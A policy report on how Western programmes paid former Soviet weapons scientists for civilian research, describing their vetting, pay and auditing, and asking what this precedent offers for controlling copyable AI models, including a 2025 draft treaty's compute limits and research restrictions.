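# Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay: what it shows about controlling AI models that can be copied

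## Background: the Soviet weapons workforce in 1991 and two ways of holding expertise

The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to develop nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. When the country broke up in December 1991, these people lost much of their income but still had their skills. Western governments feared that some of them would sell what they knew to Iraq, Iran or North Korea. From 1994 the United States, the European Union, Japan and other donors paid thousands of them to do civilian research, chiefly through the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. This policy is called redirection, a term that also covers helping weapons scientists into civilian jobs.

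Redirection assumes that weapons expertise, the knowledge and skill needed to design, make or deliver such weapons, belongs to particular people whom a government can find and pay. AI complicates that assumption because a model acquires skills by training on the products of human work, and its developer keeps the result in a file that a computer can copy. Whether a policy for people has lessons for AI models depends partly on who the Soviet specialists were and what expertise they could sell.

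### The closed cities and the hidden institutes

The Soviet Union built several hundred institutes to research, develop and produce weapons of mass destruction, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The nuclear institutes are the best documented. Their core was in ten closed cities. Soviet maps omitted these cities, and officials referred to each by the name of a city 50 to 100 kilometres away plus a postal number, so Sarov was called Arzamas-16.

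*New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999) describes what each city did. Physicists at Sarov and Snezhinsk designed warheads, and workers at Lesnoy, Zarechny, Trekhgorny and a plant in Sarov assembled them. Ozersk, Seversk and Zheleznogorsk produced plutonium, and Novouralsk, Zelenogorsk and Seversk produced highly enriched uranium. Interior ministry troops guarded the double fences around each city, and the state compensated residents with food and consumer goods that other Soviet citizens struggled to find.

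Bukharin and colleagues estimate that about 750,000 people lived in the ten cities. Some 130,000 of them worked at nuclear facilities, half in defence programmes. Sokova gives a lower population, 600,000, in *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities*. Both population figures come from the late 1990s, and the workforce of 1991 was probably larger, since the staff at Arzamas-16 alone shrank from about 25,000 in the 1980s to 20,000 by the mid-1990s. Much of the weapons work had ended before the Soviet Union collapsed. The country stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1988 and shut down ten of its thirteen plutonium reactors between 1987 and 1992, so Russia would have had too many weapons workers even if its economy had been healthy.

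The biological programme was harder to see because it violated the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. Much of it operated within Biopreparat, ostensibly a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999) reports staff numbers from Kenneth Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director for science. By his count, Biopreparat had some 40,000 employees, of whom about 9,000 were scientists and engineers. The defence ministry had roughly 15,000 more at five military institutes, and the agriculture ministry had about 10,000 working on weapons against crops and livestock. With smaller groups elsewhere, the total was about 70,000.

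That total rests largely on one insider's account and includes everyone from laboratory heads to technicians. GAO's *Biological Weapons*, a report from 2000, gives a much smaller number, "as many as 15,000 underpaid scientists and researchers". The two figures are broadly compatible, since the auditors were describing the researchers who still posed a risk after a decade of cuts. Tucker warns against dismissing the technicians, because although few of the 70,000 had doctorates, many without one had learned sensitive details on the job.

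Missile specialists worked at enterprises in places such as Miass, Votkinsk and Korolev, where the Russian social scientist Valentin Tikhonov later surveyed staff. Chemical weapons specialists are harder to count separately. The best-known count for Russia, in the National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996), groups them with nuclear and biological specialists.

### How many people had skills worth buying

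That count, from an American assessment of the ISTC, puts the core of the Russian weapons effort at 10,000 to 20,000 scientists, engineers and technicians. Another 40,000 to 50,000 people had knowledge that could interest a hostile state. GAO's figure is 30,000 to 75,000 "highly trained senior weapons scientists" at the time of the collapse, excluding thousands of junior scientists and technicians.

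The National Research Council counted people only in Russia and included technicians in its core group, whereas GAO counted only senior people, but across the whole former Soviet Union. The two estimates are also not fully independent, because the National Research Council took its numbers from the ISTC's first executive director, and GAO took its range from officials at the ISTC and its sister centre in Ukraine. Their agreement on the order of magnitude is therefore only weak evidence that it is correct.

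Bukharin and colleagues give a much larger figure, reporting that the Soviet nuclear complex employed over one million people in the late 1980s, at some 150 institutes and facilities. But the ministry in charge also ran civilian nuclear power, naval propulsion and fundamental research, and most of its employees could not have helped anyone build a bomb. A foreign buyer would have wanted to know how many people could solve the particular problem that had stalled its weapons programme. None of the counts shows that number, which may have been quite small.

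### The collapse in pay

In *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a survey of Russian scientists, Ball and Gerber put the fall in state funding for science between 1991 and 1994 at 75 percent. Official statistics show a similar fall, but only if it is measured from 1990. Boesman (1998) reproduces them in *Research and Development in Russia*, a briefing for the US Congress. In constant 1989 rubles, total research spending was 10.9 billion in 1990, 7.3 billion in 1991 and 2.9 billion in 1994, a fall of 73 percent from 1990 or about 60 percent from 1991. These figures include money from outside the state, so they need not match Ball and Gerber's exactly.

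The official numbers are, if anything, too high. Simanovsky (1998), in *Science and technology in Russia*, argues that they record budget targets which the government never fully met. He quotes the Russian science minister's admission that only a third of the 1996 science budget reached its recipients. Military research fared worse than science as a whole. Simanovsky cites an estimate that the defence industries' research budget fell fifteenfold after 1991. At Arzamas-16, managers told the National Research Council's committee that state funding had dropped to about a quarter of its earlier level.

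Accounts of the period repeatedly cite a salary of $100 a month. The National Research Council's *Introduction and Background* (1996), from the same assessment, gives this as the usual estimate for a mid-level researcher, and Simanovsky's averages of $88 in 1995 and $120 in 1997 support it. But these figures are from the middle of the decade. Pay in dollars was even lower in the first years after the collapse, when Western alarm was greatest. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011), a study of emergency grants from the financier George Soros, found that $500 was roughly a year's salary for a scientist in 1993, when the average Russian wage was about $26 a month.

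Scientists' pay also fell relative to that of other workers. In 1990 people in the science sector earned 19 percent more than the average Russian employee; by 1992, on Simanovsky's figures, they earned about a third less. Their pay often came late, too. The Soviet state had kept the scientists at Arzamas-16 in comfort because of what they knew, but Clarke (1993), in *The decline and fall of Russian science*, reported from Moscow that scientists there planned to strike that June over two-month delays in pay and shortages of food and medicine.

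The hardship lasted. *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov 2001) surveyed five of the nuclear cities and found that more than 62 percent of employees earned less than $50 a month. Fifty-eight percent of the experts had taken second jobs, and 89 percent said their living conditions had declined since 1992.

Many people left. The Siberian virology centre known as Vector lost an estimated 3,500 staff between the late 1980s and 1994. The microbiology centre at Obolensk lost 54 percent of its staff between 1990 and 1996, but only 28 percent of its scientists with doctorates, which fits Tucker's observation that some directors dismissed junior people to keep their best. Institute directors told the National Research Council's committee that a significant number of their most able researchers had taken commercial jobs inside Russia. The committee judged this loss more harmful to Russian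 science than emigration.

The number who emigrated is uncertain. A Russian statistical centre counted slightly over 2,000 departures a year from the science sector between 1990 and 1993, while Simanovsky gives 4,572 for 1992 and 5,976 for 1993. Neither series separates people who had worked on weapons from those who had not.

### What Western governments feared

Concern about the scientists grew out of broader alarm about Soviet weapons. After the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, officials in Washington worried first about who controlled the warheads. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories, who had met their Soviet counterparts during joint work on test-ban verification, then heard reports of desperate conditions at the Soviet nuclear institutes. *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) describes the prospect of a "mass exodus of weapons designers,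 testers and fabricators" to states that wanted a bomb. Germany proposed an international fund for the scientists before the end of 1991.

Under Soviet rule, weapons scientists had good salaries and could not leave. PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* explains that after 1991 they could travel anywhere and had a strong financial reason to do so. American officials most often named Iraq, Iran and North Korea as the countries of concern, and they also worried about terrorist groups. Nuclear physicists could hope for civilian work in the power industry. But in 1992 Robert Gates, then director of the US Central Intelligence Agency, told Congress that he was especially concerned about biological weapons specialists, because their skills had no civilian counterpart.

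Alessi and Lehman were arguing for a larger ISTC budget when they described the danger, and GAO was writing with a decade of hindsight. But a National Research Council workshop had already warned in March 1992 that Soviet military scientists faced growing temptations "to look abroad for opportunities to use their capabilities".

The danger was usually called brain drain. The phrase ordinarily means emigration, but here it covers any movement of weapons scientists, or of their paid services, to a foreign weapons programme, because a scientist could help such a programme without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) note that officials first imagined specialists moving abroad and only later considered the training of foreign students at institutes in the former Soviet Union. Tucker, in Issues in Science and Technology, wrote that scientists might also advise a foreign programme by email or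 sell copies of technical documents.

### Skill in a person and skill in a file

The arguments about the Soviet scientists and AI all involve the difference between selling a document and selling one's services. A document holds explicit knowledge, which people can pass on as text, drawings or data, such as a bread recipe. Tacit knowledge is skill that a person gains by practice and cannot fully put into words, such as a baker's feel for when the dough is ready. Most experts have both, and an expert who sells a document does not hand over the tacit part.

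Economists also distinguish between rival and non-rival goods. A good is rival if one person's possession of it denies it to others. The baker's working hours are rival, since a morning spent in one kitchen can't be spent in another. The recipe is non-rival because its owner still has it after a friend copies it. Tacit skill normally stays tied to rival hours, because a second person can acquire it only through practice, often with a teacher present. Training a foreign student does give another person the skill, but it is slow and takes up the teacher's time.

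AI models loosen that tie. What a model can do depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that the developer stores in a file. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's output fits the examples, many of them written by people. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model that the American company OpenAI published in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights, which fit on a cheap memory stick. Nobody can read the weights as a set of instructions, and in that way they resemble the baker's feel for dough. But anyone who has the file can copy it as easily as the recipe.

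Who has the file depends on the developer's choices and security. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. With hosted access, people use a model through its developer's servers and never possess the weights. ChatGPT users, for example, send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back, and OpenAI can refuse a request or close an account.

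A scientist's skill can move, but it can be in only one place at a time. A physicist who left Sarov for Tehran would have been missing from Sarov, and no foreign programme could buy the hours a scientist spent on a civilian project. A model's skill can be in many places at once, so paying the holder of one copy does nothing about the others. The question for this report is how far the experience of paying the scientists can guide the control of such models.

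Some people see the programmes as a usable precedent because they think governments can reduce the danger from a rare skill by giving the experts who have it secure, legitimate work. Others think copying defeats the precedent. They argue that payment could work only because each scientist had a single working life to sell, and that a file has no such limit. Sceptics about the original fear argue that weapons expertise was never easy to move, because so much of it was tacit and depended on colleagues, equipment and long practice.

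## How the programmes found, paid and checked scientists

The programmes paid scientists by the day for civilian research. A scientist who joined a project agreed to spend part of the year on it, recorded the days on timesheets and received the money in a personal bank account, usually while keeping a job at a weapons institute. Two intergovernmental centres, in Moscow and Kiev, ran the largest version of this arrangement. The US Department of Energy ran its own programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), which was also meant to turn the research into private-sector jobs. All the programmes had difficulty checking scientists' backgrounds, because the people they most wanted to reach had secret careers that only the weapons institutes and the ministries above them could vouch for.

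### The science centres in Moscow and Kiev

The United States, the European Communities, Japan and Russia signed the agreement founding the ISTC on 27 November 1992. It took effect provisionally only on 2 March 1994, according to *Protocol on the establishment of an International Science and Technology Centre*, a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. So the centre paid nobody in the first two years after the Soviet collapse, when scientists' pay in dollars was at its lowest. Even then it grew slowly. GAO counted 114 senior weapons scientists on US-funded projects in 1994, 333 in 1995 and 6,824 at the peak in 1999.

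The agreement's main aim was to give weapons scientists "opportunities to redirect their talents to peaceful activities", as quoted by the National Research Council. Its other aims were to solve international technical problems, support civilian research, ease the move to a market economy and bring the scientists into the international research community. None of these aims required scientists to give up weapons work. The National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) found that grants covered about half of a researcher's time on average. The Council's committee thought this was good, partly because even part-time support encouraged openness.

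The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), in Kiev, worked in almost the same way. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United States signed its founding agreement in 1993. It began funding projects in 1995, and the European Union replaced Sweden in 1998. Each centre had a secretariat that ran the projects and a governing board of donors and host governments that met two or three times a year. Donor countries supplied most of the senior managers. The staff who dealt with the scientists were nearly all Russian or Ukrainian, and the State Department told GAO that most of them were former weapons scientists.

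Scientists wrote a project proposal and passed it through their institute to their own government. The government had to approve it and certify which members of the team were senior weapons scientists before it could go to the centre. The host government could therefore decide whom the donors would meet. Four biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal, and the State Department had no access to their scientists.

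The centre sent each proposal to the donors, who decided independently whether to fund it. The American review, which GAO described in 2001, handled about 1,000 proposals a year. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments looked for conflicts with US policy, such as work at an institute that was cooperating with Iranian scientists in a sensitive field. Science advisers asked two or three American specialists whether the research was worth doing and what they knew about the applicants. Another review screened for military uses. It turned down a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. The reviewers also considered whether a grant would sustain a weapons institute that might otherwise have cut its research for lack of money.

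Money was short, so officials favoured projects that involved many senior scientists or were based at the institutes that worried them most. A mediocre proposal could succeed because it came from one of those institutes. Before the Moscow board's meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met its criteria, and funded 31.

The ISTC set no minimum share of weapons scientists on a project, but the United States did. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that 60 percent of a team had to have weapons-related experience. By 2001, according to GAO, American officials recommended rejecting a project if fewer than half of its scientists were former senior weapons scientists. The later threshold was lower but covered only senior scientists, so it was not necessarily easier to meet.

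Once the donors had agreed, a staff member at the centre worked with the team to turn the proposal into a project agreement with a detailed work plan. The State Department sometimes insisted on changes at this point, such as adding an American collaborator or more travel to the West. Work could begin when the centre's executive director signed the agreement.

### What a day's work earned, and how the centres checked it

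Senior weapons scientists received an average of $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. The centres capped paid time at 220 days a year, so a senior scientist on the average rate could earn at most about $4,800. But of the 6,544 senior scientists on US-funded projects in 2000, only 207 worked 200 days or more, while 3,156 worked 50 days or fewer. Fifty days at the average rate paid at least $1,000, roughly a year's wages for an average Russian worker, and left most of the scientist's year free.

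Donors also paid for computers, laboratory supplies and travel to conferences, and allowed the institute up to 10 percent of the project's cost for overheads such as heating and electricity.

Institutes had to send the centre financial and technical reports every quarter, and the centre released the scientists' pay only after routine financial checks. At least once in each project, technical specialists and accountants from the centre spent a day at the institute. They interviewed scientists in private, compared timesheets with the financial reports and looked at prototypes or experimental results. The project's Western collaborator gave the centre another view of the work. The National Research Council worried in 1996 that each project manager was already monitoring about 16 projects, on top of helping scientists write new proposals.

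The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits contractors for the Pentagon, carried out 84 audits for the State Department in 1999 and 2000. For 44 of them, it brought technical experts who could judge from logbooks and results whether the work matched the days claimed. International accounting firms also audited the centres every year. Officials in Kiev told GAO that the worst violation they had uncovered was by a scientist who charged for days he spent in hospital and later repaid the money.

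These checks covered the project fairly thoroughly but showed very little about the rest of a scientist's life. Auditors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit and could see only the records of projects that the centre funded. They had no right to find out what a scientist did on other days, or for whom. The agreements also left Russian participants free to continue nuclear weapons research at their institutes. If a scientist worked 50 days on a vaccine, the centre could confirm those 50 days but couldn't check what the scientist did for the other three-quarters of the working year.

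### The Department of Energy's programmes

The Energy Department began IPP in 1994 as the Industrial Partnering Program. GAO's audit of the programme, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), says it aimed to top up weapons scientists' salaries in the short term and to create lasting private-sector jobs for them in the long term. Twelve of the department's laboratories and plants ran the projects, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the American counterparts of Sarov and Snezhinsk.

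By October 2007 IPP had 929 projects, including drafts, at about 200 institutes. More than 80 percent of the projects focused on institutes in Russia. The department sorted them into three types, which it called Thrusts:

- Thrust 1 projects paired an American laboratory directly with a weapons institute to identify and test promising technology. They had no commercial partner, and the department used them to make contact with weapons scientists quickly. It funded 447.
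- Thrust 2 projects had an American company as "industry partner". The company had to match the department's money, either in cash or in kind, for example with staff time and equipment. There were 479.
- Thrust 3 projects were supposed to be self-sustaining businesses, and all but one received no money from the department. There were only three, and the last ended in 2001.

By 2007 the department supported only Thrust 2 projects and would not approve one without an industry partner. The partner had to join a trade body, the United States Industry Coalition, and pay dues based on its size. The coalition reviewed proposals for commercial potential and required a business plan outline.

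This made the projects vulnerable to changes at their American partner companies. When the partner on a project to neutralise radioactive waste went bankrupt, finding another took two years. A larger firm bought the partner on another project, to build up banks of chemical compounds, and then lost interest. That work sat idle for three or four years and finished eight years after it began.

At least 65 percent of each project's funding had to go to Russia or the other participating countries, so the American laboratories could keep no more than 35 percent. The money sent abroad could pay the people working on the project or cover their institutes' supplies, equipment and overheads. The department set the 65 percent minimum after an earlier GAO review, in 1999, urged it to send more of the money to the weapons institutes. Congress then passed a law capping the laboratories' share of the programme's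 funds at 35 percent.

The department also placed every participant in one of three categories of weapons experience. People in Category I had worked directly on the research, development, design, production or testing of weapons of mass destruction. People in Category II had worked on underlying technologies that could be used in such weapons, and people in Category III had no relevant experience. The department's guidance required at least 60 percent of a team to have Category I or II experience from before 1991.

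Congress was stricter in some respects. From fiscal year 2000 it barred IPP from topping up the income of anyone who had not worked on weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. That is hard to reconcile with guidance that let up to 40 percent of a team have no such background. Congress also barred payments to anyone still working on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles to deliver them. This second ban did not cover people still working on nuclear weapons, who made up much of the staff at places such as Sarov.

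The Nuclear Cities Initiative, which the department ran from 1998 to 2006, was meant to create civilian jobs in the ten closed cities and help Russia shrink its weapons complex faster. Unlike IPP, it did not pay scientists directly. It depended on an agreement between the American and Russian governments, and ended when they did not renew it. IPP had no such agreement, so foreign governments could have taxed its grants. To avoid this, the department sent the money through tax-exempt organisations: the ISTC, the STCU and the US Civilian Research and Development Foundation (CRDF).

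### One payment from proposal to bank account

Suppose a physicist at a Russian nuclear institute joined an IPP project in about 2005 to develop a detector for hidden explosives. This example follows the steps that GAO described.

The proposal would have come from an American laboratory. The manager there, called the principal investigator, listed the participants and assigned each a category. This was difficult because the Russian government would not supply the scientists' CVs. Three laboratory officials told GAO that Russian law made it illegal even to ask participants about their backgrounds, so they relied on personal knowledge and anecdote. Our physicist, whom the investigator might have met on an earlier project, would have been listed as Category I.

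The proposal then went to a board representing all the laboratories. The board's technical committees and its chairperson each reviewed it. Energy Department headquarters did a preliminary review and consulted the State Department and other agencies. If none of them objected, headquarters approved the project and certified the team. The proposal therefore went through six stages of review before any organisation outside the US government and its laboratories had examined the physicist's credentials.

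To receive money through the ISTC, participants then had to fill in a form stating whether they had weapons experience and choosing a code for it. One code was for basic knowledge of the design, construction and characteristics of nuclear weapons. The director of the institute certified the answer, and then the ministry that oversaw the institute did too.

At the seventh stage, the paying body was supposed to validate the declaration. ISTC officials told GAO that they could not verify it and relied on the institute's certificate. CRDF officials said that they had never independently checked anyone's weapons background and did not think their contract required it. The STCU did a little more, interviewing a sample of participants each year. The Energy Department reviewed the team again before work started and, on longer projects, at the end of each year. Defense Department auditors also examined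 a selection of projects, so a project could go through as many as ten stages.

Most of the ten stages re-examined the same two pieces of evidence: what the scientist had declared and what an American laboratory believed. An institute that needed the grant had a reason to exaggerate its staff's weapons experience. Scientists could also understate their experience. On one project, American officials insisted that Russian participants who had declared no weapons work were under instruction not to discuss it. GAO found that more than half of the people in a sample of IPP projects had not claimed any weapons experience, but it is uncertain how many of them actually had none.

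To pay the physicist, the Energy Department recorded the sum at one finance office and transferred it to the ISTC through another. Every quarter the physicist's team sent the ISTC an invoice, a technical report and proof that it had delivered the promised work to the American laboratory. The ISTC then paid the physicist's share, tax free, into a personal bank account. If the laboratory found a problem with the work, it was usually too late to stop that quarter's payment.

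CRDF's procedure gave the department more control but took more steps, because headquarters compared each invoice with the contract before releasing money. Across all routes, up to seven offices and organisations handled a payment.

The money often came late. GAO interviewed scientists at 22 institutes, and those at nine reported delays of three months to a year. One institute sent security devices for nuclear material containers to Sandia National Laboratories in October 2006 and waited more than four months for payment. On a project to detect hidden explosives, the American company paid the Russians' salaries itself until the government's money arrived. Department officials said they had introduced the payment procedures to protect public funds and agreed that it was time to simplify them.

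A delay that long was a strange flaw in a programme founded on the fear of what unpaid scientists might do. By 2006, most of the institutes GAO visited were paying salaries regularly, so the delay probably did less harm than it would have ten years earlier.

GAO found complete payment records for 97 projects, on which 6,453 people had received $25.1 million, an average of just under $3,900 each over the life of a project.

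### What the programmes cost and how many people they reached

The United States was the largest contributor to both centres and also ran programmes of its own, so American spending is easy to confuse with the total from all donors. By March 2001, all donors together had committed $328.5 million to projects at the two centres. The US government provided $159.3 million of this, or 48 percent, the European Union 32 percent and Japan 11 percent. Most of the rest came from smaller donors and private companies. The American share later fell. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011) put it at about a third of the ISTC's project money, with the European Union providing another third.

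The best totals for the ISTC's first seventeen years are in *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*, a 2011 WMD Junction essay by Lisa Bergstrom, who took them from the centre's annual report and press coverage.

| Programme and period | Whose money | Amount | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISTC and STCU, 1994 to early 2001 | United States, funds set aside for the centres | $133.9 million | About 9,700 senior weapons scientists | GAO, 2001 |
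| ISTC and STCU, 1994 to early 2001 | All donors | $328.5 million | About 21,000 senior weapons scientists | GAO, 2001 |
| ISTC only, 1994 to 2010 | All donors | More than $850 million | About 76,000 of all ranks | WMD Junction |
| IPP, 1994 to 2007 | United States | About $309 million | More than 16,770 of all ranks | GAO, 2007 |
| Nuclear Cities Initiative, to December 2000 | United States | About $16 million | Did not pay scientists directly | GAO, 2001 |

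Adding up these rows would count some money and people twice, because some IPP payments went through the centres and a scientist could work on both IPP and centre projects. The table also doesn't show how much support each person received. In its annual report for 2005, the ISTC recorded direct grants of $43.9 million to 24,984 scientists and team members, an average of about $1,760 each for the year.

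Early counts of the people paid need particular care. The National Research Council repeated the ISTC board's statement that about 12,500 people had received some salary support by March 1996. GAO counted 333 senior scientists on American projects in 1995 and 1,792 in all of 1996. Junior staff and other donors' projects account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The board may also have counted people on approved projects that had barely begun.

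Some institutes relied on ISTC money much more than others. The ISTC provided between 10 and 50 percent of the budget at some of the institutes the National Research Council's committee visited, but less than 2 percent at the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research centre in Moscow. At Arzamas-16, about 50 ISTC projects supported some 1,200 scientists for half their time. These scientists were roughly 5 percent of the workforce, although the share of weapons designers supported may have been much higher.

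### Graduation, Iraq and Libya

In 1996 the American government planned to phase out its contribution to the ISTC by 2003. The National Research Council advised against this because it considered the risk still high, and the funding continued. A US government budget review, *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment*, shows $52 million for the State Department's work on weapons expertise in fiscal year 2007 and $56 million the year after.

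The State Department began to "graduate" institutes individually instead of keeping to one end date. Its criteria included whether an institute could pay salaries regularly and attract money from elsewhere. The Kurchatov Institute graduated in fiscal year 2003, but the Energy Department had no equivalent test and then funded six new projects at Kurchatov and a company spun off from it. In 2007, GAO found that the Energy Department was supporting 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department regarded as no longer needing American help.

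Energy Department officials told GAO that they saw no need for an exit strategy yet. Their long-term target was to engage 17,000 weapons scientists a year by 2015, a figure derived from a 1991 estimate of 60,000 people at risk. By 2006 the department accepted that the number at risk had fallen to about 35,000, but it had not changed the target.

It had also begun work outside the former Soviet Union, at the State Department's request. A senior official described the expansion as a way to keep the programme relevant. Work in Iraq began in 2004, and by May 2007 the department had approved 29 projects there and spent about $2.7 million. Their subjects included salt-tolerant wheat and radon exposure. The security situation kept the projects short, and most had no commercial prospects.

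American officials estimated that about 200 scientists in Libya had dangerous knowledge. The Libyan government had made clear that it would keep paying them, so there was little reason to top up their salaries. The Energy Department instead worked on converting former weapons facilities and helped scientists at the Tajura nuclear research centre move into desalination and water chemistry.

By May 2007 the department had spent $934,000 on Libya, of which about $24,000 reached the country. The remaining 97 percent went to American laboratories for management and oversight, almost the reverse of the split the department required elsewhere. GAO objected that this split ignored the department's own rules. The department replied that it would continue while trying to clear up any "perceived ambiguities" in the law.

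### Russia leaves and the ISTC moves to Kazakhstan

Russia ended the largest part of the work. On 11 August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev announced that the country would withdraw from the ISTC. For nine months nobody knew what would happen to the existing projects in Russia. The Moscow Times counted 355 of them, worth about $155 million. In June 2011 the government agreed to let projects with approved funding finish and to leave the ISTC by 2015.

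The official explanation was that "the mission has been accomplished," in the words of Sergei Kislyak, the Russian ambassador in Washington, who had helped negotiate the centre's creation. Russia had more money for science by then, and many Soviet-era specialists had retired or died.

WMD Junction also lists motives that had little to do with the scientists. Officials had long complained about the centre's tax exemption, and the security services feared that the centre exposed Russia to military and commercial espionage. The atomic energy ministry, which had coordinated Russian participation, had become Rosatom, a state corporation competing with the donors' nuclear industries. Bergstrom argues that Russian scientists strongly supported the centre but no longer had the political influence to save it.

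Members of Congress also objected in 2008, when they learned that some institutes receiving American money were working on Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr. American officials suspected Iran of using the civilian project as cover for a weapons programme.

The remaining members drew up a new agreement in 2015 to continue the ISTC, which now has its headquarters in Astana. For a recent governing board meeting, it listed representatives from Armenia, the European Union, Georgia, Japan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Norway, South Korea, Tajikistan and the United States, but none from Russia.

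The centre still presents itself partly through its cumulative totals. In a talk in Astana, its executive director, Karina Angelieva, gave them as more than 4,700 projects, about $1.5 billion and 85,000 scientists (Angelieva 2025, *Kazakhstan*). Two months earlier, the Kazakh government's *80th ISTC Governing Board Meeting in Tokyo* (2025) had given more than 4,500 projects and more than 76,000 scientists, almost the same number of people as in 2011. Neither set of figures shows how many participants had ever worked on weapons. The Kazakh statement is more useful on recent activity, reporting that over the previous ten years more than 50 projects in Kazakhstan had involved some 1,500 scientists and experts and cost over $100 million.

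Much of the ISTC's current work would suit any agency for scientific cooperation. In December 2025 its board approved three Japanese-funded projects: a study in Kazakhstan of how wild cereals adapt to radioactive contamination, and research in Tajikistan and Armenia on producing hydrogen. None of the descriptions mentions former weapons scientists. A designer who was 35 when the Soviet Union collapsed would have been 69 by then.

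The programme still works on security, but its emphasis has moved from individual scientists to laboratories, emergency services and regulation. In August 2026 a three-day regional workshop covered ISTC members' concerns about securing biotechnology research. In November the ISTC helped organise a conference in Bishkek on laboratories' capacity to deal with diseases that pass from animals to people.

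## The view that employing the experts is a precedent for AI

People who treat the science centres as a model for AI start from the belief that most experts with a dangerous skill would rather live at home, support their families and do interesting work than sell that skill to a hostile buyer. Defenders of the ISTC made this argument in the 1990s. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, cited the ISTC in a plan for the people who design AI models.

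### What the programmes' defenders argued

The fullest early defence is the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). Its committee visited 13 institutes, met about 100 scientists and found that they were "now earning enough money to survive in their present establishments". It concluded that they were less likely to emigrate, except perhaps to Europe or the United States. The committee thought this modest income was enough because it believed the scientists already wanted to stay in Russia and do work that would benefit the country, so a grant did not have to match what a foreign government might offer.

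Alessi and Lehman made the same argument two years later, when the programme had grown. By July 1998 the ISTC had funded 593 projects worth nearly $175 million, with more than 21,000 participants. That is about $8,300 per person, including equipment and overheads, for projects that lasted 30 months on average. Alessi and Lehman wrote that the scientists preferred to stay at home and that the centre let them do so "with dignity and with a living wage". They conceded that "some people have their price", but described the centre as a "safety valve" that had helped prevent a mass departure. Alessi had been the first American member of the centre's governing board and Lehman was the board's chairman, so both had a stake in its reputation.

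The defenders thought that more than money kept people in place. Scientists had lost prestige as well as income, and the National Research Council's committee feared that demoralised people would be easier to recruit. Several countries reviewed every proposal, so a grant showed scientists that foreign specialists valued their work and made other funders more willing to help.

The committee put even more weight on contact with foreigners. It "strongly" believed that scientists with Western colleagues would be less likely to accept offers from unfriendly governments or return to weapons research. Contact also opened up the institutes. Under Soviet rule, scientists had known little about the work of even neighbouring laboratories, but by March 1996 more than 100 ISTC projects involved two or more institutes. The committee thought this openness mattered most in biology. Offensive and defensive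 research there look almost the same until the last steps towards a weapon, and the treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections.

Western collaborators had less contact with the scientists than this argument requires. Many of those named in proposals made perhaps one short visit a year, and they could not use grant money for the trip. In 1995, only 7 percent of the scientists on ISTC grants had a background in chemical or biological weapons.

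The National Research Council wrote that the ISTC could reduce scientists' incentives to sell what they knew but could not stop determined espionage. One or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could still do damage.

The committee also gave the Russian government some of the credit. The state still controlled the movements of people with security clearances, especially in the closed cities. The committee thought tight control and a remote location had made it harder for a foreign buyer to lure scientists away from Arzamas-16 than from elsewhere. So the defenders' own account credits both pay and restrictions on movement, and it can't show how much each contributed. *Future ISTC Objectives and Goals*, a chapter of the same National Academies assessment, warned that ending the grants suddenly could increase the danger, because some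 of the most important institutes relied on them to pay their staff. A government that adopts this approach may therefore have to keep paying for a long time.

### The 2025 draft agreement

MIRI's plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft treaty with commentary. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would locate the world's AI chips and limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

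These limits would not last if research continued. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods divide the computation needed for a given level of ability by three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years (10²⁴ divided by 3⁵), which is below the level at which anyone would check. The draft therefore has to restrict research as well as the use of chips.

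Article VIII would restrict research on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on methods of training across scattered sites to escape monitoring. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and better ways of making them. An international office would classify each kind of restricted work as prohibited or as controlled, meaning allowed under supervision. Governments would agree not to fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

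Article IX deals with checking. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in fields close to the restricted ones, explained the rules to them and punished violations. The international office could also use three methods of its own:

- American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were now working in neighbouring fields.
- The office would monitor the same people's employment status.
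- Auditors would work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories and projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research.

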